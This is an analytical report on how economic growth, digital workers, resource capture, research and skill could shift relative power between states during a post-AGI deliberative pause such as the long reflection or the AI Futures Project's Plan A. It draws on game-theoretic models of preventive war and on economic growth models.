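# How relative power between states can shift during a deliberative pause after AGI

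## What the pause suspends and why shares of power still matter

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the work that people can do. Several writers on the long-term future have proposed that, once humanity has survived the arrival of AGI, states should hold off for a time on projects that later generations could not undo, and use that time to decide what they want the future to contain. The standard example of such a project is launching self-copying probes towards other stars. This period is called a deliberative pause, and the treaty or understanding by which states would keep it is a restraint agreement.

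During the pause, factories would keep producing, populations would keep growing and scientists would keep working, at different speeds in different countries. One state's relative power (its capacity to prevail in a conflict or a bargain, as a share of all states' capacity) could therefore rise substantially even if every state fully complied with the agreement. Would such a shift wreck the pause, and which of its causes could an agreement control? No state has entered such a pause, so the evidence consists of theory, economic models, a few published plans and some historical parallels, a few of them close.

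### The long reflection

William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, gave the idea its best-known form, which he called the long reflection, in two podcast interviews in 2018. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects the relevant passages.

Aristotle thought deeply about ethics and still defended slavery, and MacAskill expects that people today hold some moral beliefs their descendants will find just as bad. If humanity settles the galaxy while it holds those beliefs, it will spread them. He wants humanity to reduce the risk of extinction to roughly zero, then spend a very long time working out what is of value before it does much about "moving to the stars". He pictures ten billion people arguing about this for ten thousand years, which is one hundred-thousandth of a billion-year future.

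The proposed pause is fairly narrow. It suspends space settlement and any attempt to build civilisation in one particular direction. MacAskill wants "as little locked in as possible". He would also rule out handing the question to a clever AI with orders to find out what is right and do it, which he calls reckless. AIs could produce arguments, and perhaps new experiences that bear on moral questions, but people would make the judgements, at least at first.

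A lot still happens during the pause. MacAskill imagines AIs running the economy and poverty ending before the reflection proper begins. He welcomes people becoming cleverer, better informed, more empathetic and better at cooperating, since these changes look good on almost any moral view. If people still disagree at the end, he suggests a compromise in which different parts of civilisation pursue different values. He also floats a cruder scheme of dividing the universe into ten billion shares, perhaps a thousand galaxies each, and letting people trade them.

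Nobody has settled how long the reflection would last, but the EA Forum's 2022 encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* collects the estimates. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, wrote of "centuries (or more)" in his book *The Precipice* (2020). The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, suggested perhaps tens of thousands of years, and MacAskill went as high as a million in the second interview. Ord places the reflection second of three stages. In the first, humanity escapes the present period of high risk and reaches what he calls existential security, and in the third it fulfils its potential.

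MacAskill mainly discusses people and their value systems, and he says that how the pause would work still needs a great deal of study. One large gap is how rival states would coordinate for ten thousand years.

### Whether safety can come first

Felix Stocker raised an early objection to the order of Ord's stages. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), he doubts that anyone can remove the risk of extinction without first making the choices that the reflection is for. Permanently ending the risk of nuclear war, the danger people understand best, might take a world government or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and people would want to reflect on whether to have either. MacAskill's cleverer humans raise the same problem, because whether people should alter themselves is also a question for the reflection. A pause would also be hard to enforce. If the first group to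 reach the galaxy keeps it, each group has a reason to leave early, and the more likely it seems that someone will leave, the less anyone gains by waiting. Stocker thinks only authoritarian institutions could prevent this, and creating them would be another irreversible choice. The economist Robin Hanson also attacked the idea of a long reflection in 2021. The EA Forum entry concludes from such criticism that safety and open options trade off against each other throughout, so the process may not divide cleanly into two stages.

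Stocker thinks the best reply is that the reflection might be short. He cites an estimate that all the thinking humans have ever done comes to about 10^36 computations, and that a computer the size of a planet could do 10^42 a second. If computation can solve moral questions, a machine might settle them within days, before anybody had time to defect. He isn't persuaded, because someone would have to build the machine first, with all the same dangers on the way, and moral philosophy may not be the kind of problem that more computing can solve.

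A simpler and seemingly better reply is that MacAskill asked for as *little* as possible to be locked in, which is a matter of degree. A treaty that forbids interstellar probes for a century settles something, but far less than a world government does. The objection refutes the tidy sequence but not the weaker claim that some routes to safety close off far fewer options than others.

But the ways of pausing that close off the fewest options also leave relative power between states important. Under a world government, relative power wouldn't matter much, because states would have no separate armies. A treaty leaves each state with its own territory, economy and forces. The more a pause keeps humanity's options open, the more it depends on rivals who can still threaten each other and who continue to grow.

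### Plan A, a shorter pause

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a more concrete proposal for a pause. Its scenario, *AI 2040*, sets out an agreement between the United States and China called Plan A. The group recommends this agreement but does not forecast it. It expects superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human experts) in 2030 without such a deal and in 2040 with one.

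Under Plan A, the United States and China agree first, and other states join later as observers who follow the rules and share the proceeds. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, describes the core of the deal. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones (the planners expect to find 98.5 percent of them) and move them all into data centres that both sides can audit. Until the mid-2030s, AI keeps improving under a shared ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. They then hold it at about the level of the best human experts while AIs at that level work on alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people want. The deal also caps how many robots and how much compute, or AI hardware, each country may add in a year, and it requires AI companies to publish their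 algorithms. Around 2040, if the alignment work has succeeded, governments give AIs the final say over decisions such as nuclear launches.

Plan A lets the economy grow very fast. According to a review of the scenario, *Plan A by AI 2040*, US output grows by a bit over 80 percent a year from 2033 to 2039. The reviewer finds that high and guesses 30 to 60 percent, which would still be unprecedented for a large country.

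Plan A's delay is meant to make AI safe, not to serve as a long reflection, although people in the scenario do debate which values to give the AIs and its epilogue deals with how to divide up the galaxies. MacAskill chooses a long period because the questions are so important, whereas Plan A's pause is short because its planners expect agreements to decay. Astral Codex Ten points out that the two START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted a few decades between them. The 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors miss might also be enough for a secret project to produce a decisive advantage after somewhat more than a decade. And as chips and algorithms improve, dangerous AI needs less hardware, until verification becomes impossible. All of this points to a pause of "decades and not centuries".

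These worries apply more strongly to a pause of ten thousand years, and no advocate of one has answered them in comparable detail. Its designers consider even the short version unlikely. In their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox report odds of 5 to 20 percent that anything like Plan A happens.

The two proposals differ less in their implications for relative power than they seem to, because ten years at 80 percent growth and ten thousand years at half a percent both give one state ample time to outgrow another.

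### Why a state might fight over a loss that has not happened yet

Political scientists have a good explanation for why shares of power still matter when every state has agreed to do nothing drastic, and it doesn't assume that anyone is greedy or deluded.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational governments ever fight, since war is destructive and there is always some division of the disputed goods that both sides would prefer to fighting. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A state that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise now not to use that strength, because no court above the two states can enforce the promise.

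For example, suppose states A and B share something worth 100 a year, and a war would give the winner all of it but permanently destroy a tenth of its value. A has a 40 percent chance of winning today, so fighting is worth an average of 36 a year to A (40 percent of 90) and 54 to B, and both prefer a 40–60 split to war. Now suppose both know that A's chance will rise to 60 percent next year and stay there. From then on, A can expect 54 a year from fighting and will not settle for less, so B will get at most 46 a year if it waits, compared with an average of 54 if it fights now.

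A would sign a treaty that kept the 40–60 split forever, but next year it would have every reason to break it, and B knows this. The most A can offer is the entire 100 this year. That gives B 46 more than fighting would have, but a loss of 8 a year cancels the gain in under six years, so B attacks unless it cares very little about the future.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a simple test for this. Let Δ be the rise in the growing state's chance of winning and *d* the fraction of the value that war destroys. Patient states are sure to fight if Δ × (1 − *d*) > *d*, that is, if the shift is worth more than what war would destroy. In the example, the shift is worth 18 a year and war destroys 10. If A's chance had risen by only five points, the shift would have been worth 4.5, B would have got 59.5 a year by waiting, and peace would have held. When war destroys a tenth of the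 value, the threshold is a rise of about eleven points.

The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. Powell's general condition compares the surplus from peace with the shift in each period, so the danger comes from shifts that are both large and rapid. If A gains the same twenty points at two a year, it has ten years to compensate B, and each year's concession has to cover only a small loss. In a calculation based on the logic of Powell's model, the sudden jump leads to war unless B values next year's income at least 15 percent below this year's. With the gradual rise, peace is possible as long as B discounts the future by at least about 1.6 percent a year.

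That last figure is somewhat doubtful in this setting. Choosing to reflect for ten thousand years suggests that people don't discount the future much, and governments might not either if lifespans grow long. A state that patient would fear the end point however slowly it came.

Fearon stresses that a declining state can attack without fearing invasion, because "it fears the peace it will have to accept". In a deliberative pause, that peace would include the settlement that ends the reflection, which would decide who gets which galaxies and how much each party's values count. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, which applies Fearon's work to AI, uses the rule of thumb that a settlement divides the stakes roughly in proportion to military strength. By that rule, a state whose share of world power fell from half to a fifth during the pause would lose most of what it could have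 expected from the settlement, even without a war.

Historical evidence moderately supports the argument. The historian A. J. P. Taylor held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive one. Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared the growth of Russian power. He notes that they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and he thinks the fear of decline made them more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself.

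If war would destroy half of what is at stake, no shift in power is large enough to meet the formula's condition for war, even one from no chance of winning to certainty. Nuclear powers may well be in that position. But Powell's argument also applies to any other act that destroys some of what is at stake but lets a party lock in a share before its position weakens, such as a coup. Leaving a pause early to send out probes would also count. Such an act might destroy far less than a war. If it destroyed only 3 percent of the total, a shift of little more than three percentage points would be enough to meet the condition.

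Rivals' beliefs matter too. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) grants that AI may never give the United States a dramatic advantage, but warns that adversaries who expect one might take extreme preventive action. It suggests that the United States demonstrate that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. In Fearon's model, good intentions don't help much, because B is worried about what A will be able to demand. *Freeing Thucydides*, another essay that builds on Fearon and Powell, proposes that powerful AI systems could serve as the missing enforcer. That would largely remove the commitment problem, but both sides would have to see the systems as trustworthy, and nobody has established that at the start of a pause.

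Fearon describes an older remedy, in which a rising state limits its new strength or transfers some of it. European powers did this when they let rivals make matching territorial gains, a practice diplomats called compensation. The remedy works only for kinds of strength that a state can measure and hand over.

### Five sources of uneven growth

During a pause, power could shift between states in at least five ways:

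- Permitted economic growth lets one country's factories, power plants and robots multiply faster than another's.
- Digital minds, which run on computers and can be copied, could add to a state's workforce far faster than births or immigration ever have.
- A state may take resources that nobody yet uses, in the deep sea or elsewhere in the solar system, without launching anything towards another star.
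- Some research stays legal, and work on medicine or on AI safety can turn out to have military uses.
- Even if the agreement freezes the list of techniques that states may use, some of them will get more out of the same techniques than others.

A treaty could limit some of these sources more easily than others. Inspectors can count robots, and Plan A's designers think inspectors can also count nearly all the chips. It is much less clear what anyone would count to limit skill. For each source, it matters whether other states could see a gain while it was still small, and whether the state that made the gain could cap it, share it or give it up.

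## How differences in growth become shifts in power

There is a reasonable argument that none of these five sources should matter much. If one state finds a good way to grow, its rivals can copy it, so a state that starts with a third of the world's resources should still have about a third after the world has grown.

### Why shares might stay put

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, called this idea the strategy-stealing assumption. He applied it to a contest between people and AIs that don't share their values. He suggested that for anything such an AI could do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could do something analogous. If the AIs held 1 percent of the world's resources and people held the rest, people could split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AIs, copy what the AIs did, and expect to keep 99 percent. Christiano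 offered this as a premise for other arguments and listed eleven ways it could fail.

Jessica Taylor proved the underlying result in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. Her players compete for a fixed total under rules that treat them all alike. A coalition with two thirds of the players can split into two groups, each as large as the opposing coalition, and have each group independently choose its actions in the way the opponents choose theirs. All three groups are then in the same position, so each gets a third of the total on average. In general, for any whole number *k* above one, a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players can secure at least that fraction of the total on average. With two equal states, *k* is 2, and each can secure half by copying the other's strategy.

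The guarantee rises in steps, so a coalition with 60 percent of the players is sure of only half. In one game, five players each pick red or blue, and everyone who picked the more common colour pays a dollar into a pot for the rest. Two players who agree to pick different colours will always beat the other three as a group. Minorities have no guarantee at all. If players must name a number from 1 to 1,000, and only those who match the majority's number share the prize, a majority that agrees on its number in private takes nearly everything. A bloc of states that wrote the world's technical standards in private could perhaps do something similar.

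The assumption has several weak points that matter for states. One is that states start from different positions. Taylor concedes that the best way to gain resources depends on facts such as where a player is, so a rival would have to copy a method for choosing a strategy that suits its own situation, and it isn't obvious how to do that. A country with a large desert can cover it with solar panels, but that strategy doesn't help a cloudy neighbour. Copying also requires knowing what the other side is doing, which is hard when states keep secrets.

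The total isn't fixed either, because states can destroy it. In a toy game from the debate over Christiano's assumption, only one of two rivals can win. The first values its own victory at 3, the other's victory at 2 and the ruin of both at 0. The second values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. The first can concede, wait or strike, and striking gives it a 60 percent chance of winning and a 40 percent chance of ruining both. If it waits, the second gets the same options, and if both wait, they toss a coin. The second would strike, because that gives it a 60 percent chance of winning instead of 50. The first therefore expects 1.8 from striking, 1.2 from waiting and 2 from conceding, so it concedes. Both had the same weapon, but the first lost because it minded ruin more. In a deliberative pause, the states that care most about the reflection would be in its position.

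Smaller states can also free-ride. If the United States and China pay for the inspectors who keep the pause going, other states can invest the money they save. A government may also be unable to persuade its citizens to match a rival that reinvests half of everything it produces, because people want things besides power. Christiano's worries about AI itself apply less strongly. AIs may be easier to train towards aims that are simple to check, which would favour a state that wants more factories over one that wants a wiser population, but that advantage should fade if researchers solve alignment.

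For two large and similar states, then, constant shares are a reasonable starting point, and any shift needs a specific cause.

### An accounting of power

The formula below, devised for this report, adds a term for force to a production function that economists commonly use. Nobody has tested it on a pause.

P = m × Y

Y = e × A × K^α × L^(1−α)

P is a state's power and Y is its yearly output. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly output responds to extra machines, and is about a third in today's economies. The other terms match the sources of uneven growth as follows.

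| Term | Meaning | Source of uneven growth |
|---|---|---|
| K | machines, including factories, power plants and robots | permitted economic growth |
| L | human and digital workers | growing populations of digital minds |
| ceiling on K and L | the land, energy and minerals a state can use | resource capture |
| A | the technology a state has | allowed research |
| e | the fraction of best practice a state attains | unequal skill |
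| m | the share of output a state turns to force | none; governments choose it |

Because the terms multiply, the ratio between two states' power is the product of the ratios of their terms. A state that is 20 percent ahead in skill and 50 percent ahead in technology is 80 percent ahead overall, other things equal. Adding machines without adding workers raises output less than proportionally. With α at a third, doubling K alone raises output by 26 percent, while doubling both K and L doubles it.

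The formula leaves out a lot. Weapons last for years, so power also depends on past output, and a small state can deter a far richer one if its nuclear missiles could survive a first strike. The formula does capture latent power, the capability a state has but doesn't use. A government can raise m much faster than it can build an economy, and raising it from 3 percent of output to 30 multiplies power by ten.

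### What a small gap does over time

Suppose two states, North and South, start with equal power and differ only in how fast they grow. If growth compounds continuously and the gap is *g*, North's power after *t* years is 2.718^(*gt*) times South's. A gap of one percentage point makes North about 2.7 times as powerful after 100 years, with 73 percent of their combined power, and about 22,000 times as powerful after 1,000. Over MacAskill's ten thousand years the ratio would reach 44 digits, so something must stop it from growing before then.

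Power shifts very little each year. If a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of power, a one-point gap in growth rates changes that chance by a quarter of a percentage point in the first year, far less than the eleven-point jump that made war certain in the earlier example of the commitment problem. But a South patient enough to join a long reflection would care about how power shifts over the long run.

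Under Plan A, economies would grow so fast that small differences in growth rate would soon produce large differences in size. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, describes an economy that roughly doubles every year, a little faster than the 80 percent growth described earlier. If North and South started at equal size, and North doubled its output every year while South grew by 80 percent, North's economy would be about 2.1 times as large as South's after seven years. Astral Codex Ten gives an example with a wider gap, in which the United States grows by 150 percent a year and China by 100 percent. After ten years the American economy is nine times as large as China's and "could easily crush its rival". Plan A would confine AI-assisted growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor. Monitoring would reveal a gap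 early, but closing it would depend on the plan's caps on robots and compute.

South can make up for some of this by spending a larger share of its output on force. If both states begin at 3 percent and South is willing to go to 40 while North stays at 3, South can match a North that is thirteen times as rich. If North's economy grows one percentage point a year faster, South could keep up for about 260 years. If North's economy doubles each year while South's grows by a factor of 1.8, South could keep up for about 25. These estimates are optimistic, because South can't invest the money it spends on force in growth.

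A gap that stays constant for centuries is also a strong assumption, since followers learn from leaders. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models a leader and a follower whose technology, use of AI and hardware all affect one another. Simulations across thousands of combinations of assumptions produced two broad outcomes. In some, the spread of technology and slow investment erode the lead. In others, feedback is strong enough for even a modest lead to grow into extreme dominance. This can happen without an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, because the leader learns from using its systems and reinvests what it earns.

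This matters for a pause because an agreement could forbid an intelligence explosion but leave the slower routes open. Sytsma finds that a follower can delay or avoid being dominated through those routes, and that acting while the gap is small works much better than acting later. His model assumes that AGI works reliably and can perfectly replace human labour, and it takes saving rates as given. It is therefore better evidence about which mechanisms are possible than about how likely each is.

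Other economists expect much smaller shifts. In *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power*, Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye (2026) simulated the world economy to 2100. Even with transformative AI, the United States ends with 25.3 percent of world output and China with 16.9 percent, a ratio of 1.5 to 1. Two economies that were equal in 2026 would reach that ratio if one grew about half a percentage point faster each year. In this model, capital flows to wherever technology is best, and the United States keeps its technological edge all century. Rivals in a tense pause might block those flows, which could slow the leader by reducing foreign investment or hurt the follower by cutting off its access to foreign machines. It isn't clear which effect would be larger.

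### Gaps that keep widening and gaps that stop

A gap in growth rate between two states keeps widening the ratio of their outputs, while a gap in level keeps one state ahead by a fixed multiple. If North stays at 90 percent of best practice and South at 60, North will produce 1.5 times as much with the same resources, even after a thousand years.

The same difference between two states can produce either a stable gap or one that keeps growing. Suppose North reinvests 40 percent of its output and South 30. In an ordinary economy, North ends up with more machines per worker, but each extra machine adds less than the last, so the standard growth model gives North a lasting lead of only about 15 percent. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review what happens once machines can do all the work, including building more machines. The growth rate is then the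 saving rate times the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, minus the rate at which machines wear out. If a machine can build half a machine a year and 5 percent of machines wear out each year, North grows by 15 percent a year and South by 10. North is twice as large as South after 14 years, and its lead keeps growing. Digital workers would have this effect in the formula because factories could produce both K and L, so neither would run short.

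Differences in skill also become differences in growth, at least while there is room to build. If both states save 40 percent of output, but North runs its machines at 90 percent of best practice and South at 60 percent, North grows by 13 percent a year and South by 7 percent. In today's economy, the same difference in skill would only make North's output a fixed multiple of South's.

That room is limited, though Trammell and Korinek think a hard limit is far away. They point out that the world uses energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. If energy use rises in step with output, a five-thousandfold increase would take about 280 years at 3 percent growth. It would take 16 years at the pace in the AI Futures Project's economic model, which has world output growing roughly 200-fold during the 2030s.

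Suppose that North and South start with equal output and can each grow to 1,000 times that level before they run out of land and energy. North grows by 3 percent a year and South by 2. North reaches its ceiling after 230 years, when it is ten times South's size. South keeps growing and catches up after 345 years. If North's output instead doubles each year while South's multiplies by 1.8, North reaches its ceiling after ten years at only 2.9 times South's size, and South catches up less than two years later. For a ceiling of C times present output, the peak ratio between their outputs is C^(1 − South's rate/North's rate), using continuously compounded rates. For a given ceiling, the peak therefore depends on the ratio of South's growth rate to North's, which is about 0.67 in the first case and 0.85 in the second.

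After that, the power ratio settles at the ratio of the two ceilings. If North has three times the usable land and energy, it ends up three times as powerful, however the race went. Capturing resources is therefore unusually important, because it changes the final ratio. This also means a return to equality isn't safe to rely on, because a North with ten times South's power at the peak could take unclaimed resources, or South's own, which would make the ceilings unequal.

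Whether ceilings work this way depends on how far machines can substitute for land. In the example, no number of extra machines can make up for missing land. Trammell and Korinek mostly study a softer case, in which machines can always substitute a little further and land earns about 5 percent of income. Output still levels off if technology is frozen. But if two states have equal land and one saves 40 percent of its income while the other saves 30 percent, the first eventually produces well over 200 times as much as the second, though this takes centuries. The gap then stops widening, but it is still big enough to decide any conflict. Differences in research matter even more in the softer case. With a 5 percent land share, long-run output grows twenty times as fast as technology, so a state whose technology grows a tenth of a percentage point faster per year has output that grows two points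 faster.

### Whether growth undermines cooperation

States can also try to take each other's share directly. The game-theory paper *When Growth leads to Zero-sum Conflict* (Delgado-Vega and Lee, 2024, revised 2025) argues that growth makes this more tempting.

In one model, two players own a pie between them. In each period, each player either adds a fixed amount to the pie or tries to take a fixed fraction of it from the other. If both try to take, neither gains. A player keeps only its own share of what it adds, but the fraction it can take is worth more as the pie grows. For example, if each player has half the pie and can either add 1 unit or take a sixty-fourth of the total, both will stop adding once the pie passes 31 units. After that, they will try to take from each other forever, and neither will gain.

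Patience doesn't sustain cooperation in this game, as it often does in repeated games where players who care about the future fear punishment. A player who has enlarged its share can defend it, so the worst punishment available is a stalemate at the new shares. Each period also adds only a fixed amount to the pie, so the benefit from further growth shrinks relative to the pie's size. Beyond some size, cooperation has to fail. Both players know this, so neither gains from restraint just before that point or, by the same reasoning, in any earlier period. Each therefore does whatever benefits it most immediately. The player with the smaller share starts taking from the other first, while the player with the larger share keeps adding to the pie, and their shares become more equal. Delgado-Vega and Lee show that the result still holds if the pie has a maximum size.

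The model only partly fits states. Its pie is a collective good, so each player's work enriches both players in proportion to their shares, whereas a country's factories mostly enrich that country. The model better fits things that states would hold jointly during a pause, such as the shared proceeds under Plan A or the galaxies they plan to divide at the end.

Economies also grow proportionally, and Delgado-Vega and Lee accept that fast enough proportional growth can sustain cooperation. In a rough calculation with their set-up, two states have equal shares and look only one year ahead. If their joint efforts make the total grow by 80 percent a year, an attempt to take more is worthwhile only if it gains over 14 percentage points of share. If the total grows by 2 percent, half a point is enough. At a resource ceiling, where growth stops, any gain is enough. So a boom like Plan A's may be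 the safer part of a pause, and a reflection of ten thousand years would spend nearly all its time in the dangerous period of little or no growth.

The model also assumes that conflict destroys nothing. Delgado-Vega and Lee find that if conflict destroys enough, the threat of it can again sustain cooperation, and nuclear war would surely destroy enough. But states are unlikely to threaten nuclear war over a seabed claim or a slightly larger army, and a rival could gain a lot through such small steps. To limit these steps, the paper points to institutions that make it harder to take a larger share, and that tighten quickly as the total to be divided grows. A restraint agreement built on that principle would need its strictest limits on new claims and armaments late in the pause, once growth had slowed.

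## Permitted economic growth

Advocates of a pause welcome ordinary economic growth, so a restraint agreement would probably put loose limits or none on factories, mines and power plants. Some states would build them faster than others.

### Why output could double every year

A shortage of workers limits growth today. If a rich country built twice as many factories this year, it wouldn't have enough workers to staff them. This is why rich countries consume most of what they make. AGI that could also run robots would lift that limit, as in the fully automated economy that Trammell and Korinek describe.

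In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimated that such an economy could double its physical output roughly every year if it reinvested everything, using the production methods of 2017 and no new technology. He used the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to find how much steel, electricity and machinery each needs to expand. He then calculated the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together.

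The price of robots hardly slows this growth. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of technical posts that does a similar calculation with 398 industries, finds that output would still double in about two years even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as expected.

Both calculations measure physical output in units such as tonnes and kilowatt-hours, because prices would change too much for GDP to be very meaningful. Physical output also suits comparisons of relative power, since military strength depends more on physical goods than on GDP.

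Many people doubt that growth will be nearly this fast. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes Krier, a critic of the plan, who thinks its designers are wrong to expect explosive growth soon. A different RAND report from Sytsma's estimated that embracing AI agents could make an economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. That is far below a yearly doubling, but after twenty years a state with this gain would still be about twice the size of a rival that started out the same size and didn't get it.

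The disagreement is mostly about whether AI will ever do all the work. *The AI Industrial Explosion* treats forecasts of slow growth as predictions that full automation won't happen, whereas a scenario with a pause after AGI assumes that it nearly has. The work still left to people may not limit growth much. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short again.

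The boom would take time to start. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, robot production now doubles about every three years, and a shortage of one component, high-precision reducers, limits humanoid robots to roughly 500,000 a year. If a pause began soon after AGI, most of the factories would not exist yet, and nearly all of the uneven growth would happen during the pause.

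### What sets each state's rate

If every state doubled its output every year, shares of power would not change, but growth rates depend on several factors that differ between countries. The table compares pairs of states that start at equal size and differ in one respect. The growth rates come from *The AI Industrial Explosion* and compound continuously, so a rate of 0.79 multiplies output by 2.2 in a year. The last column is calculated from those rates.

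| What differs | Faster state | Slower state | Size ratio after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of output reinvested | all (0.80) | half (0.40) | 7.4 |
| Source of energy | fossil fuels (0.79) | solar panels and batteries (0.45) | 5.5 |
| Factory hours | around the clock (0.79) | as now (0.56) | 3.2 |
| Time to build a factory | six months (0.70) | two years (0.59) | 1.7 |

The saving rate matters most in this comparison and is the factor governments can most easily change. Binder expects states that control the machines to reinvest most of their output to stay competitive. This conflicts with the aims of a long reflection, whose advocates want people to have the leisure and wealth to think. If a state spent half its output on its citizens, its economy would double only about every 20 months, and a rival that spent nothing on its citizens would soon have an economy several times larger.

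Fossil fuels allow faster initial growth than solar panels because they need less equipment per unit of energy, but this advantage may not last. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that building an economy four times the present size would use up most of the world's recoverable oil. Coal could support growth for much longer, but with catastrophic damage to the climate. Unless the restraint agreement also covered emissions, it would favour the state most willing to accept that damage.

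Sunlight also differs between countries. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, in its fourth part, uses energy payback time, which is how long a power system takes to produce the energy that went into building it. This time limits growth even if all the energy the system produces goes into building more of the same system. Solar capacity with a payback time of one year can grow at a continuous rate of at most 100 percent a year, and the limit is twice as high in a desert with twice the sun.

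Differences in industrial base matter early on. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that as the United States moved to the fast growth path, its energy production would take about four years to double and about two more to double again. The delay comes from its current mix of industries. Machinery makes up 1.1 percent of American output but would make up 17 percent of the fastest-growing economy, and primary metals would rise from 0.6 to nearly 7 percent. During this transition, saving more than about 70 percent of output wouldn't help, because there wouldn't be enough machine builders to use the money.

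A country that already makes a lot of machines and metal would be closer to the right mix, and might reach the fast path a year or more before the United States. China seems the obvious candidate. It would also do well in an earlier phase, in which AIs direct human workers before robots replace them. *The industrial explosion* argues that this phase alone could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, and the gain would presumably be largest in countries with many factories and many experienced factory workers.

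A head start can matter as much as any of these. Binder points out that when output doubles every year, a state that starts two years earlier produces four times as much. If the follower then grows at the same rate, the leader keeps its fourfold advantage. Under today's 3 percent growth, a two-year head start gives a state only about 6 percent more output.

Population would matter much less to a state's power than it does now. Binder thinks a small state with automated industry could field far more firepower than a much larger state without it, and that many countries have the raw materials. This makes the economic boom harder to regulate, because a treaty between the two largest economies would leave out other states that could also build an automated economy.

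### Whether a leader could outgrow everyone else

In the cases so far, each state has its own fixed growth rate. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson of the think tank Forethought considers a more worrying case, in which growth speeds up as an economy gets larger. He calls his conclusions tentative.

If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes never change, so an American economy eight times as large as the British one would stay eight times as large. After AGI, a country could turn output into more workers, who would produce more output. Together with existing feedback loops, such as the one between output and research, this could make the growth rate rise over time. A country that starts ahead would then grow faster than its rivals because its economy is larger.

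Davidson illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k is a constant. A country's growth rate is k times its current output. Suppose North starts with 60 units of output and South with 40, and k is set so that North first grows at 10 percent a year and South at 6.7 percent. After five years North has 120 units and South has 60. After nine years North has 600 and South has 100, so North's share has risen from 60 percent to 86 percent. North's output becomes infinite after ten years, so the equation can only apply until some resource runs out. But Davidson thinks output could eventually double in weeks, which could be fast enough for a leader to pass 99 percent of the world's output.

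Trade weakens this argument. Countries that trade freely grow as a single economy, so the largest trading bloc matters more than the largest country. If the United States kept its present quarter of world output but stopped trading with other countries, the countries producing the other three quarters could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to stop trading without being outgrown.

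Davidson finds it plausible that the leader in AI would come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States from about 25 percent to about 70 percent. This figure works if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio of US output to the rest of the world's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

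No country can make everything it needs. Computer chips are the clearest example, because companies in many countries each supply an essential step. Davidson accepts that cutting off trade would be costly, but even if it reduced every country's output to a third, the leader would still have more than half of what remained. With output doubling every year, it would recover within a couple of years. A leader in that position might not have to cut trade at all, and could instead demand terms that kept it growing faster than everyone else.

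He takes more seriously the objection that laggards can copy. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology invented elsewhere. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. A rival can also buy a robot and take it apart to see how it works.

Market forces would push technology outwards too. Davidson imagines American AIs telling German workers how to build robots in German factories, since America has a limited supply of workers and factories. Competing AI companies would fight for that business. Those first robots, and the robots they went on to build, would be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid sales that made America richer. Davidson thinks a small group might do so after seizing power in a coup, or a bloc of allies might do it to authoritarian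 rivals by extending today's export controls on chips. He is least certain about this part of the argument.

A bloc that did succeed could later split in the same way. If 51 of a hundred equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Partners who foresee this might refuse to form the bloc at all. Davidson suspects that shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a single country has a government to prevent it from splitting.

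Davidson doesn't discuss how a deliberative pause would change the argument. If machines do all the work and technology stands still, doubling the number of machines doubles output, and the growth rate stays constant however large the economy gets. Growth accelerates only with something extra, usually better technology. A pause that froze technology would therefore remove most of the advantage of size, although large producers might still gain from specialisation and experience. Differences in saving, energy and industry would remain, as would any lead a state had already built up.

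### How much copying helps

Whether a lead erodes or grows into dominance in Sytsma's RAND model also depends on the spread of technology. In a simple model of catch-up, if a leader's technology improves by 2 percent a year and a follower closes a tenth of the remaining gap each year, the gap settles with the leader 20 percent ahead. If AI made the leader's technology improve by 50 percent a year and the follower copied no faster than before, the leader would end up six times as advanced as the follower. Copying would have to speed up along with invention to keep the gap at 20 percent.

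In an automated economy, even the smaller of these gaps keeps increasing the leader's size relative to the follower's. If frontier machines can expand output at a continuously compounded rate of 60 percent a year, machines that produce a sixth less can expand it at only 50 percent. If the two economies start at the same size, the leader's is about 2.7 times as large after ten years and about 7.4 times as large after twenty.

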